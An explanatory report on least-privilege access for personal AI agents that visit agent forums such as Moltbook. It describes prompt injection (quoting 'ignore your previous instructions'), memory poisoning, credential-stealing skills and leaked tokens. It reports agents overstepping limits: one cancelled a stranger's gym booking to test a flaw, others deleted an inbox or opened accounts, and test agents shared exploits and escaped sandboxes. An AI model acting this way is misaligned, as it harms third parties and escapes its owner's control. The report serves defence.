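# Least-privilege delegation for personal AI agents on open public forums

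## Personal agents, agent forums and what an owner hands over

A personal agent is software in which a language model acts for one person, its owner, through tools and accounts the owner has connected. It can answer mail, move appointments, edit code or pay a bill with the owner's authority. Since January 2026, many owners have also let their agents take part in agent forums, public sites where AI agents read and post and where no owner can vet the other participants. Least-privilege delegation means giving an agent only the access its current job needs. This is awkward in practice because the jobs change from hour to hour and the program that reads strangers' posts is usually the same one that reads the owner's mail.

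The best-known agent forum is Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026 and Meta bought on 10 March. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, installs faster, which made the software accessible to less technical owners.

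Moltbook has far fewer human-verified or active agents than registered ones. On 6 June 2026 the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents, but only 206,839 of them, about 7%, were "human-verified", meaning a person had claimed them. The number of registered agents had barely grown since 3 March, when it was 2,852,409 according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted roughly 185,000 active agents, which had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

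### How a personal agent works

The core of OpenClaw is a program called the gateway, which runs all the time on the owner's computer or a rented server. It connects the owner's chat app, such as WhatsApp or Telegram, to a language model and a set of tools. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that OpenClaw shares with its many imitators. The gateway assembles a context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "open this file". The gateway carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, until the model stops making tool calls. The agent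 can therefore affect the world only through tools, and removing a tool also removes the effects that depend on it. Whatever a tool returns, including a web page written by a stranger, becomes part of the context the model uses to choose its next step.

According to OpenClaw's security guide, these tools let the agent run arbitrary commands, read and write files, reach network services, and message anyone if the owner has connected WhatsApp. Command-line access is by far the broadest of these, because the agent can do whatever the owner could do by typing commands into her own machine.

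To use outside accounts, the agent needs credentials, which are secrets that prove to a service that it should accept a request. A credential can be a password or an API key, a long string that a program sends with each request instead of logging in. Most services accept an API key from whoever presents it, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. OpenClaw keeps credentials in a hidden folder outside the workspace, the folder where the agent does its file work. This separation does not by itself block access to them. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, tools look in the workspace by default, but a tool that receives a full path can reach files elsewhere on the machine. Preventing that takes a sandbox, an enforced boundary around the files, network and programs that an agent's actions can reach.

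The model retains nothing between calls, so the gateway has to supply its memory as text each time. This text comes from the current conversation and from plain files in the workspace, which hold operating instructions, a persona, the owner's preferences, long-term memory (MEMORY.md) and dated daily notes. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that a new conversation starts with MEMORY.md and the notes for today and yesterday loaded. When a conversation grows too long, the gateway first runs a silent turn in which the model saves to disk whatever seems important, without the owner reviewing it. The gateway then condenses the older part of the conversation into a summary.

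These files guide the agent but don't restrict what it can do. If an owner writes "never touch the wallet" in the operating instructions, the agent can still spend the money. According to OpenClaw, a memory note can likewise record that an action needs approval but cannot enforce that requirement.

Agents learn new tasks from skills. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes a skill as a zip file of text instructions with optional scripts, and notes that OpenClaw users were already sharing thousands of them on a public site, ClawHub. Any script in a skill runs with the agent's access, so OpenClaw advises owners to treat skill folders as trusted code.

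Finally, a scheduled check makes a personal agent act without a prompt from its owner. OpenClaw's developers call it the heartbeat. In the original design, the agent kept a short checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, and the gateway woke the model at intervals to work through it, by default every 30 minutes in most setups. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes these checks as turns in the main session, the same conversation in which the owner chats with her agent. Newer releases make the check a scheduled job that the owner can edit or delete, but it still runs in the main conversation, every 30 minutes unless the model provider sets another interval. In the January 2026 version that Zhang and colleagues examined, the chat window did not show the owner the check's prompt or tool calls, and when the model concluded that nothing needed attention, the gateway suppressed its reply.

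### How an agent joins Moltbook

Moltbook resembles Reddit. It has topic communities, called submolts, with threaded comments and votes that add up to a score called karma. Agents use it through its API, the interface a site offers to programs, and they learn how to do so from a skill that Moltbook publishes. Willison recorded the procedure two days after the launch, and Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, documented it over the following weeks:

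1. The owner sends her agent one line of text, containing a link to Moltbook's skill file and a request to follow the instructions there.
2. The agent downloads the skill and registers with a single web request, for which it needs no earlier credential. Moltbook issues it an API key for all later reading and posting, along with a claim link.
3. The agent passes the claim link to its owner, who confirms by email and by publishing a post on X. The post ties the agent's account to hers.
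4. The agent adds Moltbook to its own scheduled check.

The claim post shows that a person is behind an account, but not what that person wants or what software the account runs. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the link to a person as optional. This is consistent with the fact that nobody had claimed 93% of registered agents by June. People can also post directly by copying the web requests that agents send. In late February Moltbook added a puzzle that a language model can solve easily and a person only slowly, but a person can have a model solve it.

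The fourth step deserves the most attention from an owner. At launch, the skill instructed the agent to fetch a file from Moltbook's server every four hours or more and follow the instructions in it; on 5 February 2026 the interval became 30 minutes. The owner agrees once, and her agent then follows whatever the file contains at each fetch. Willison commented that everyone had better hope the site's owner never turned on its users or lost control of the server.

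Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, found six changes, and measured activity before and after each. Around 1 March, the operators rewrote the recurring checklist and added a rule against posting just because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. The comparison covers only four days after the change and has no control group, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The broader pattern is more convincing. Agents tended to follow the checklist's steps, while advice in the reference files mostly had no visible effect. Anyone who can edit the checklist can probably change the behavior of many privately owned agents within an hour.

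The owner gets uneven value in return. Of the 1.3 million posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, 63% were in a single community, and about two thirds of those were automated attempts to mint cryptocurrency tokens. A classifier found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases. Some posts are useful, though. Willison was impressed by an agent's account of how it had learned to control an Android phone remotely, and Chen and colleagues reproduce a post about a skill that turns a doctor's medical newsletter into a podcast for the commute. Posts like these are the best reason to send an agent to a forum, but they are unavoidably strangers' suggestions about what to install and run.

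### Strangers' text in the owner's conversation

Chen and colleagues point out that Moltbook's agents work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding agents, and visit the forum on the side. When such an agent makes its half-hourly visit, the operator's checklist and strangers' posts enter a context that already contains the owner's standing instructions and recent requests. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text. OpenClaw puts markers around fetched pages and incoming messages to label them as external and untrusted, but the markers are also text and work only as far as the model follows them.

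Prompt injection exploits this arrangement by planting text in material the agent reads, to make the agent follow someone other than its owner. A crude example is a post that begins "ignore your previous instructions"; a subtler one might pose as a routine verification step. OpenClaw's developers say that prompt injection "is not solved", even with strong standing instructions. They advise owners to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit what it could do if that happened.

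The scheduled check makes matters worse because it runs by default in the owner's main, private session. OpenClaw reserves MEMORY.md, the file of long-term facts and decisions, for that session and advises against loading it in group chats. An agent that visits a forum during the check therefore reads strangers' posts in the session that holds the most information about its owner.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of this in MissClaw, an isolated replica of Moltbook that they built. They seeded it with false claims about software security, financial decisions and academic references, let OpenClaw agents come across the claims during scheduled checks, and then asked the agents ordinary questions. The posts contained no commands, so this was not prompt injection. In the worst conditions, the false claims misled the agents 61% of the time within the same session. Ordinary memory-saving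 carried the claims into long-term files at rates of up to 91%, and they influenced up to 76% of later answers in fresh sessions. These results come from software released on 24 January 2026. OpenClaw has since added rules that keep memory files of untrusted origin out of the automatic context and stop untrusted material from being promoted to long-term memory. Those rules address the later stages of this process but do not change the first, the shared conversation.

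*Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular, describes the danger as a combination of authority (access to privileged systems or private resources), exposure (reading text that an attacker can influence) and action (the ability to cause external effects). It adapts Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which describes how data gets stolen. Irregular's version also covers unauthorised spending, deleted files and lasting corruption, such as when an agent copies a malicious post into its own checklist and later treats it as its owner's wish. These attacks need authority, exposure and action together. An agent on a forum is there to read other people's posts, so an owner who wants it there can only limit its authority and its means of action.

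The principle for doing so is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as a rule for designing secure systems. Under this rule, every program and every user should hold only the privileges that the job needs. For an agent, a privilege is one thing it is technically able to do, such as reading a mailbox or running a command, regardless of what its instructions permit or its owner expects. The main benefit Saltzer and Schroeder gave was a limit on the damage from accident or error, so the rule was never only about attackers.

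### One owner and four test cases

Take an invented owner, Ruth, a freelance programmer. She runs OpenClaw on her laptop, under her own user account, and over a few weeks she has connected the following:

| What Ruth connected | Why she connected it | What the agent is able to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Sort messages, draft replies | Read everything, write to anyone as Ruth, open password-reset messages for her other accounts |
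| Calendar | Arrange meetings | See where she will be, invite people, cancel appointments |
| Code repository | Fix small bugs | Read clients' private code, change it, delete it |
| Command line | Run tests, install packages | Do whatever Ruth's user account can do, including read stored credentials |
| Wallet holding $200 | Pay for small online services | Send the whole balance to any address |
| Moltbook API key | Read and post on the forum | Publish anything under the agent's name |

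Each connection was reasonable when Ruth made it. But in every row, the right-hand column is broader than the middle one, and some connections extend the agent's access further. Mail can unlock accounts that Ruth never connected, and the command line can reach the secrets behind most of the other connections. Her agent visits Moltbook every 30 minutes, mostly while she is doing something else. A visit needs only the connection in the last row, but the agent can use all six during it.

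Four situations, each of which could arise in an ordinary week, put any set of permissions to the test.

1. A post asks the agent to publish a private file. The author presents it as a way for agents to compare setups, and asks each reader to reply with the contents of its notes or configuration. Ruth's notes include a client's name and an unannounced product. The harm is done once the agent has both read the file and posted it, and deleting the post later may not help.

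2. The forum's own database leaks, as Moltbook's did within days of its launch. An outsider now has the agent's forum key, Ruth's email address and any private messages the agent has sent there. Nobody has deceived the agent or touched the laptop. What the outsider can do depends on what the forum held and on where else the leaked key works.

3. A thread recommends a skill that contains hostile code. The skill does what the thread promises, tidying up calendar invitations, and also runs a script that collects credentials and sends them to a stranger. One of the most popular early posts on Moltbook, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, described such a case: a scan of 286 skills had supposedly turned up one credential stealer disguised as a weather tool. In this situation the model need not misbehave after the installation, since the script does the damage by itself.

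4. The agent oversteps a request with no attacker involved. Ruth asks it to clear old newsletters out of her mailbox, and it also deletes a folder of receipts that arrived from the same senders. This is overreach, an action beyond what the owner asked for, taken without any attacker. Every credential is in the right hands and no hostile text is present, so a filter that looks for malicious posts would find nothing to stop.

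## Where the harm has come from so far

Three of Ruth's four situations have close counterparts in the public record of 2026. Moltbook's database leaked, attackers planted credential stealers in OpenClaw's skill registry, and agents took actions their owners had not asked for. The exception is the situation in which someone uses a post to trick an agent into publishing a private file. Agents have posted secrets on Moltbook, and many posts there are written to manipulate their readers, but no published account appears to trace a theft or a financial loss to a particular post.

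Much of this record consists of demonstrations that harm was possible. For example, a researcher who finds an open database has shown what a thief could have taken, which is a weaker finding than evidence of a theft. The table sorts the main incidents by cause and separates demonstrations from actual harm.

| Cause | What happened | What researchers showed could happen | Privilege behind the damage |
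|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of the forum | Moltbook left its database open | A stranger could post as any agent and rewrite any post | A forum key that controls the whole account; freedom to put other secrets in messages |
| Hostile skills | Attackers published more than a thousand credential-stealing skills | Hostile skills can pass a scanner | Running code that can reach stored credentials |
| Flaws in the software | Owners left control panels open to the internet; a poisoned code library ran on some machines | One click on a link could give away control of an agent | A single token that commands every tool |
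| Hostile posts | Agents posted what look like keys and passwords | Planted text can steer an agent | Reading secrets and posting in the same session |
| Overreach | An agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list; another opened a dating profile | The gym behavior recurs in a simulation | Acting on outside services and opening accounts in the owner's name |

### The open database at Moltbook

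Until the early hours of 1 February 2026, four days after Moltbook's launch, anyone with a web browser could read and change its database. The fullest account is *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz. Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service that expects customers to publish the kind of key that was visible. Moltbook's mistake was not setting up row-level security, a separate setting that protects the data by controlling which records each request may read or change. Without it, the public key worked like an administrator's. Schlicht had said publicly that he wrote none of the site's code and left it all to AI.

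The key opened about 4.75 million records. Three groups of them matter most to owners:

- 1.5 million API tokens, any one of which was enough to take over an agent's account.
- 35,000 email addresses, which belonged to owners and to people who had signed up for early access to another Moltbook product.
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, stored without encryption. In some of them, agents had sent each other OpenAI API keys in plain text.

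Wiz could also edit posts, and changed one to prove it. This is arguably worse than the leak, because agents read Moltbook on a schedule and act on some of what they read. An intruder could have added instructions to a popular post, still under the original author's name, and waited for thousands of agents to fetch it.

The repair took just under three hours from Wiz's report, and it came in pieces. All times are UTC, on the night of 31 January:

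| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer through X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports the flaw |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that it can still change any post |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks changes to posts |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one of them with 29,631 email addresses |
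| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the last of them |

For over an hour after the first fix, strangers could still change what the agents read, although they could no longer see the agents' keys.

The exposure certainly happened, but it is unknown whether anyone exploited it. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed and describes no misuse by others. However, the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly also found the flaw independently. Wiz says the episode raises doubts about the integrity of posts, votes and karma from those days.

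An owner had no control over Moltbook's settings, but she could limit how much a leak there would harm her. If Ruth's forum key got out, a stranger could post as her agent, which would be embarrassing but confined to Moltbook. Anyone holding one of the OpenAI keys, however, could run models at its owner's expense. Those keys reached Moltbook's database only because agents could both read them and put them in a message. Wiz thinks users assumed that the messages were private.

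### Hostile skills

The clearest record of deliberate attacks on owners comes from ClawHub, the public registry of OpenClaw skills. The problem turned out to be much worse than suggested by a popular Moltbook post about one credential stealer among 286 skills.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that spread malicious skills through ClawHub. The security firm Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January and disclosed the campaign on 1 February. By 5 February another security team, Antiy CERT, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, then inflated download counts and ratings so that the copies ranked above the originals. Once installed, the skills instructed agents to search the places where software usually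 stores credentials and to send out any they found. The stolen data included API keys for language models, passwords saved in browsers, cryptocurrency wallet data and SSH keys, the files that programmers use to log in to servers and code repositories.

To publish on ClawHub, the attackers needed only one text file and an account more than a week old. Nobody checked who they were, so their twelve accounts looked like any other new publisher's.

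The bad download turned into a theft because the skill had access to the whole machine. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, OpenClaw skills run code with the agent's full system permissions. A skill that tidies calendar invitations doesn't need Ruth's SSH keys, but if she installs it on her laptop under her own user account, its script can read them.

Published estimates of how many skills are malicious differ widely. *SoK* gives a rate of 36.8% for the early registry, while *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports less than 1% in a snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills taken on 20 April. Program analysis flagged 2,473 of those skills as suspicious. Researchers then ran the flagged skills, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious. Part of the drop may be real, because the registry grew quickly and its operators removed many bad skills between the two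 studies. But the definition of "malicious" probably matters at least as much. In the April study, three out of four flagged skills were not confirmed as malicious, so any figure based on automated flags alone is likely to be too high.

Scanners also disagree with one another. *After the Party* (2026) compared three security scanners' verdicts on the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three had covered, and found that they disagreed on 23,702 (38%). In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) report from a separate analysis of 67,453 skill submissions that only one of three scanners had flagged more than 80% of the skills identified as malicious, while all three had flagged 0.69%. They attribute this to how the scanners are designed. VirusTotal, which OpenClaw brought in to check its registry, mainly looks for bundled malware, while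 SkillSpector looks for risky meaning in a skill's instructions. An attacker can write a skill to get past either one, and OpenClaw itself has said that VirusTotal scanning is "not a silver bullet".

So a clean scan is only weak evidence that a skill is safe. Download counts are hardly better, because the ClawHavoc attackers faked them. *After the Party* also found that downloads did not reliably predict whether a skill would stay listed, after controlling for its age and when it was created.

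Removing malicious skills after they are discovered seems to work better than screening for them. *From Instructions to Exploits* could identify only 23 of its 627 malicious skills when the registry was checked again on 15 July, 19 of them labeled malicious and four labeled suspicious. Everything from the two publishers responsible for most of the 627 was gone. But removing a listing doesn't help an owner whose passwords a script has already sent away. All these figures count skills, and it is much less clear how many owners installed one or what they lost.

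### Software flaws and open control panels

An attacker can also attack the gateway directly, without going through the model or the skills. The best-known gateway flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, affected OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, according to Zheng and colleagues. The software accepted a gateway address from a web link, connected to it without asking, and sent it the token that authenticates the owner. An attacker therefore only had to get an owner to click a prepared link.

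With that token, the attacker could take full control of the owner's OpenClaw and run code on her machine. This is the worst case for a personal agent, because the token has no limits of its own. Whoever holds it can do everything the agent can, not just read the calendar or post on Moltbook. In Ruth's case, that includes using all six connections, including the wallet.

Zheng and colleagues describe a vulnerability and its possible consequences but name no victim, although they introduce the flaw as an example of actual breaches. It belongs with the demonstrations until someone documents a breach that exploited it.

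Open control panels are closer to real harm. Zheng and colleagues recount that in March 2026 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that hundreds of OpenClaw administrative interfaces were reachable from the public internet. They were leaking complete configuration files, including API keys, chat bot tokens, and OAuth secrets, which let one program use an account at another service without its password. An attacker needs no clever method, because the owner has put the panel where anyone can find it, with every credential in one place. As with Moltbook's database, the credentials were exposed, but it is unknown how much was stolen.

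A third incident did put hostile code on machines. Attackers obtained the publishing credentials for Axios, a widely used code library, from its maintainer and released a malicious version. During installation, a script in it automatically fetched a remote-control program suited to the victim's operating system. Zheng and colleagues say that this affected environments where people deploy OpenClaw, and that a security product, OneSEC, found evidence of the code running on affected computers. An agent that can install packages, as Ruth's can, may install such a release during an ordinary task.

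The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that OpenClaw's developers fixed more than 40 vulnerabilities in February alone. That number reflects both how new the software was and how many people had suddenly started looking for flaws in it, so it's hard to tell from the number how unsafe OpenClaw was compared with other software.

### Hostile posts

Moltbook's content is public, so researchers have been able to measure how much of it is hostile. The most direct attempt is *Agents in the Wild*, in which Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched the site's first nine days of content for patterns typical of attacks. In 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 27,269 agents, they found 15,915 instances, about 3% of everything written. They labeled 61.5% of these "API injection" and 31.9% social engineering, which means deceiving or persuading the reader into doing something harmful. They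 classed only 3.7% as prompt injection. Under a broad definition of prompt injection, much of the social engineering would also count, because it aimed to turn agents against their instructions. For example, one heavily upvoted post used the language of liberation to urge agents to question and break their safety guidelines.

These counts may be inaccurate because pattern matching can't reliably distinguish an attack from a warning that quotes one, and the categories are loose. The paper's example of prompt injection is a post that describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes working code to exploit it, which is a hazard but not prompt injection.

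The claim that attacks get rewarded is also weaker than it looks. Zhang, Mei and colleagues report an average score of 309.3 for attack posts and 51.3 for normal posts. But the four highest-scoring posts, which they all class as social engineering, have about 2.77 million points between them. The data contain at most 15,915 attack posts, so these four must account for over half of all attack-post points. The site also had a publicly documented voting flaw and, for part of the period, a database that strangers could edit. The difference in comments, 8.0 per attack post against 3.8 per normal post, is smaller and probably more informative.

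The same study classified 4.9% of agents' responses to such posts as compliant, 7.5% as warning about the post or reporting it, and 17.0% as treating it as an interesting philosophical question. A compliant reply doesn't show that the agent acted on the post, since an agent may write that it has freed itself and then continue its usual work. Checking whether it did anything else would require logs from its owner's machine, which Moltbook's public pages don't contain.

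The evidence that agents gave away secrets is somewhat firmer. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) reports API keys, passwords and seed phrases among 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first twelve days. A seed phrase is a list of ordinary words from which anyone can reconstruct a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Some of these strings may be invented examples or dead keys, and the findings don't show why agents posted them. An agent may have followed instructions in a hostile post or just described its setup in too much detail. Either way, it could leak a secret because it was able to read it and to publish without anyone checking the post first.

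Overall, Brach and colleagues judge that early Moltbook was a "harmless slopocalypse", a flood of low-quality machine text, with some remaining risk of rare but serious outcomes.

Laboratory results, several of which Zheng and colleagues summarize, give more reason to worry. In one study, Wang and colleagues attacked a live OpenClaw installation and succeeded 24.6% of the time at baseline. The rate rose to between 64% and 74% once they had corrupted any one of the agent's capabilities, identity or knowledge. In another, Tan and colleagues used multi-step attacks that left lasting instructions in the agent's workspace, and succeeded 95.5% of the time even against models that resisted simple prompt injection well. Irregular considers the whole population of agents, and compares Moltbook to a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) that owners join voluntarily. Anyone who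 controlled the shared feed could in principle redirect many agents at once. Such control was available for a while on the night when Wiz could edit any post, though that doesn't show anyone used it to redirect agents.

The closest real case began outside Moltbook. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that started with a prompt injection and ended with a rogue copy of OpenClaw, with full system access, installed on thousands of computers without their users' consent. According to the security firm grith.ai, Cline had set up an automated workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. On a public issue tracker, as on Moltbook, a model reads what strangers write. The important difference is probably how much an attacker could reach through the model. Cline's workflow must have offered some route, direct or indirect,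 to the software that Cline's users install. Many Moltbook accounts give access to much less. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and an account that somebody created in bulk to promote a crypto token has no connected inbox that an attacker could steal from.

The lack of traced losses is less reassuring for someone like Ruth, whose agent is one of the minority with access to mail, code and money.

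### Agents that went further than anyone asked

The best-known case of overreach concerns a pilates class. Andrew Bird, an AI technologist in Melbourne, was using OpenClaw with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to manage his mail and calendar and to book restaurants. In April 2026 he asked it to get him into a class that was often full. ABC News in Australia reported what followed on 10 August, and the BBC took up the story a day later. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of the BBC's article, gives the sequence:

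1. The agent found a way around the gym's limit on advance booking and put Bird into classes months ahead.
2. Bird wondered whether it could also move him up the waiting list for an upcoming class.
3. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancelation went through. It then told Bird that he had moved from fourth place to third.
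4. Bird asked it to undo this. It couldn't, so he had it write a security report and alert the gym.

The agent's own message and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, both refer to a removal from the waiting list, although some coverage describes a removal from the class itself. According to ASD (2026), Bird had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it.

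According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, Bird had asked whether there was a way to move up. A person might have answered "yes, but you'd have to delete someone" without doing it, but the agent found out by deleting someone. An instruction to report back after testing would have come too late, because the test itself did the harm.

This was possible because the gym was missing a check, which was the gym's responsibility, and because Bird's agent could send any request to the booking system. A tool that could only book and cancel Bird's own classes would not have affected the stranger, whatever the model concluded about the gym's security. Bird's mail and calendar connections, which look far more sensitive, were not involved.

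Most of what is known comes from Bird and from messages the agent sent him, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* uses the word "reportedly". But the security firm Aikido reproduced the behavior with a simulated gym and the same model in OpenClaw, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. The agent got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs and canceled another (fictional) member's reservation in two. Ten runs are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that the model usually bent the gym's rules in this setting and less often harmed another customer.

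Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discusses the gym incident alongside much more serious events at AI companies. OpenAI disclosed that agents in its own tests had left messages for later agents inside the company's systems, and had used them to share exploits and credentials before breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. Those agents had no private owner and were working in a test environment, so they are weak evidence of how often a personal agent will misbehave. But in both cases, people set a goal, something blocked it, and the agents kept looking for a way around the obstacle.

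The MoltMatch case is milder and closer to the subject of forums. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do. The agent made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began to screen candidates. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP, quotes Luo saying the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

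Whether this was overreach depends on how one reads "other platforms". Luo's agent arguably did what he said, since a dating site for agents is a platform and he hadn't excluded it. He learned afterwards how broad his instruction was. The privilege that mattered was the ability to open accounts and describe him to strangers without being limited to a list of permitted sites.

AFP found a second problem on MoltMatch, which people sometimes conflate with the first. One of the most popular profiles used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no agent and had never consented. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's pictures. If so, this was ordinary impersonation, and no limits that careful owners put on their own agents would have protected her.

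Other agents have deleted an owner's inbox, published damaging material about people, and lost money.

### What dominates the record, and what it misses

The main cause of harm depends on what one counts. The failure at Moltbook exposed the most credentials, with 1.5 million tokens exposed by a single wrong setting. Hostile skills account for the most deliberate attacks with a plausible route to an owner's passwords. Hostile posts far outnumber the skills in either campaign, but there is the least evidence that they had consequences. Overreach accounts for only a handful of well-known cases, but these include the most concrete harm to an identifiable person.

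Still, this ranking partly reflects where people can look. ClawHub and Moltbook are public, so a research team can download either one and count what it finds, but the laptops where agents do their work are private. Security companies also have commercial reasons to search for flaws and publicize them, and a leaked database or a registry full of malware makes a clear finding with a large number in it. The findings can still be correct, but a cause can look rare just because nobody can count it.

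Theft through a hostile post is probably the most undercounted kind of harm. Suppose a post persuades Ruth's agent to send out an API key, and a month later she sees a strange charge. The key could also have leaked through a skill, an open panel, Moltbook's database or her own carelessness. To trace the theft to the post, she would need a record of what the agent read on that visit and what it did next. In early versions of OpenClaw, the chat window didn't show the scheduled check's tool calls. So the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

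Overreach, by contrast, becomes public only when the owner notices it, recognizes it as more than a glitch, and is willing to tell people. Bird wrote about the gym in April, the press picked it up only in August, and he has since deleted his post and declined a BBC interview. A story about pilates or dating is also much more likely to spread than one about a missing folder of receipts. There are likely many dull cases for each strange one, and the dull ones may well do more damage in total.

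Both measurements of hostile content also stop in the first days of February, when Moltbook was new, badly secured and full of people trying things out. The site has since changed owners and OpenClaw has changed a good deal, so those rates may not hold today.

Nobody knows how many tasks personal agents complete without trouble. This is the biggest gap in the record, because without that number we can't calculate how often the agents cause harm. AI companies can at least attempt such a count for their own tests. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken out of cybersecurity exercises into real systems, it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. The review missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. No one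 has the transcripts to run a similar search for agents on private machines.

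## What least privilege requires of an agent with open-ended tasks

To apply least privilege, whoever grants access has to know what the job is. That is realistic for a program that prints invoices, but Ruth connected six services to her agent because she didn't know what she would ask of it next. It may need one mail folder on Monday and a client's code on Tuesday. A fixed set of permissions that covers her whole week gives the agent far more access than it needs in any given hour.

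*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent connected to GitHub. If the owner uses an older type of access token with GitHub's "repo" permission, the agent gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the owner can open, and 16 of them can make changes. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. A token limited to reading that repository would suit this task but be useless for the next one, fixing a failing build. But the broad token is dangerous. In May 2025 the company Invariant Labs reported that instructions planted in a public repository could steer an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them.

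### Setting privileges for each task

An agent's privileges can be set afresh for every task, but something then has to translate each request into permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request like "triage these tickets" states a goal but not the permitted operations, recipients or time limit. The permissions that services offer don't supply these details either. A typical one, "files.read", lets a program read files but doesn't specify which ones, for what purpose, or when the task ends.

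Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software can predict which permissions a request needs. The study used 600 requests from an invented company, each labeled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of them and had it predict the permissions for the other 100. Compared with granting every permission, a fixed limit for each department removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

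But the model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, did so in only 11% but granted something unnecessary in 42%. Noyan had decided in advance that the rate of withheld permissions must be below 10% for real use, and neither model achieved that at any setting.

Both kinds of error seem to be common. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and also included ones they didn't. Making the predictions stricter would remove some excess permissions but block more legitimate work, so an owner can't solve the problem that way alone.

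Forum visits add another weakness, because these predictions depend on a description of the task. Noyan warns that the model will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with the description. Ruth writes the description herself when she types a request, but on a scheduled visit to Moltbook, much of it comes from the site's checklist, which Moltbook's operators can change at any time. It would be safer for Ruth to set the permissions for these visits in advance. She can do this because a forum visit is one of the most predictable things her agent does, and reading and posting there require only the Moltbook key.

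### Five places to limit access

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which to apply least privilege. The table applies them to the case where Ruth asked her agent to clear old newsletters out of her mailbox and it deleted her receipts.

| Level | What it limits | What Ruth could set |
|---|---|---|
| Tools shown | Which tools the model can see | Mail tools only, without the command line or wallet |
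| Calls | Whether the current step needs a given tool | No deleting until the agent has finished searching |
| Arguments | The files, recipients or amounts in a call | Deletion only in the inbox, never in the receipts folder |
| Data returned | How much of a tool's output the model sees | Senders, subjects and dates, but not message text |
| Sub-agents | What a helper agent receives from the main one | A helper that sorts subjects cannot delete anything |

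Hiding tools is the simplest of these and stops the agent from spending money while it tidies the mailbox. It wouldn't protect the receipts, because the task needs a tool that deletes mail. The limit on arguments would protect them, but it is harder to set because Ruth has to think of the receipts folder before anything goes wrong.

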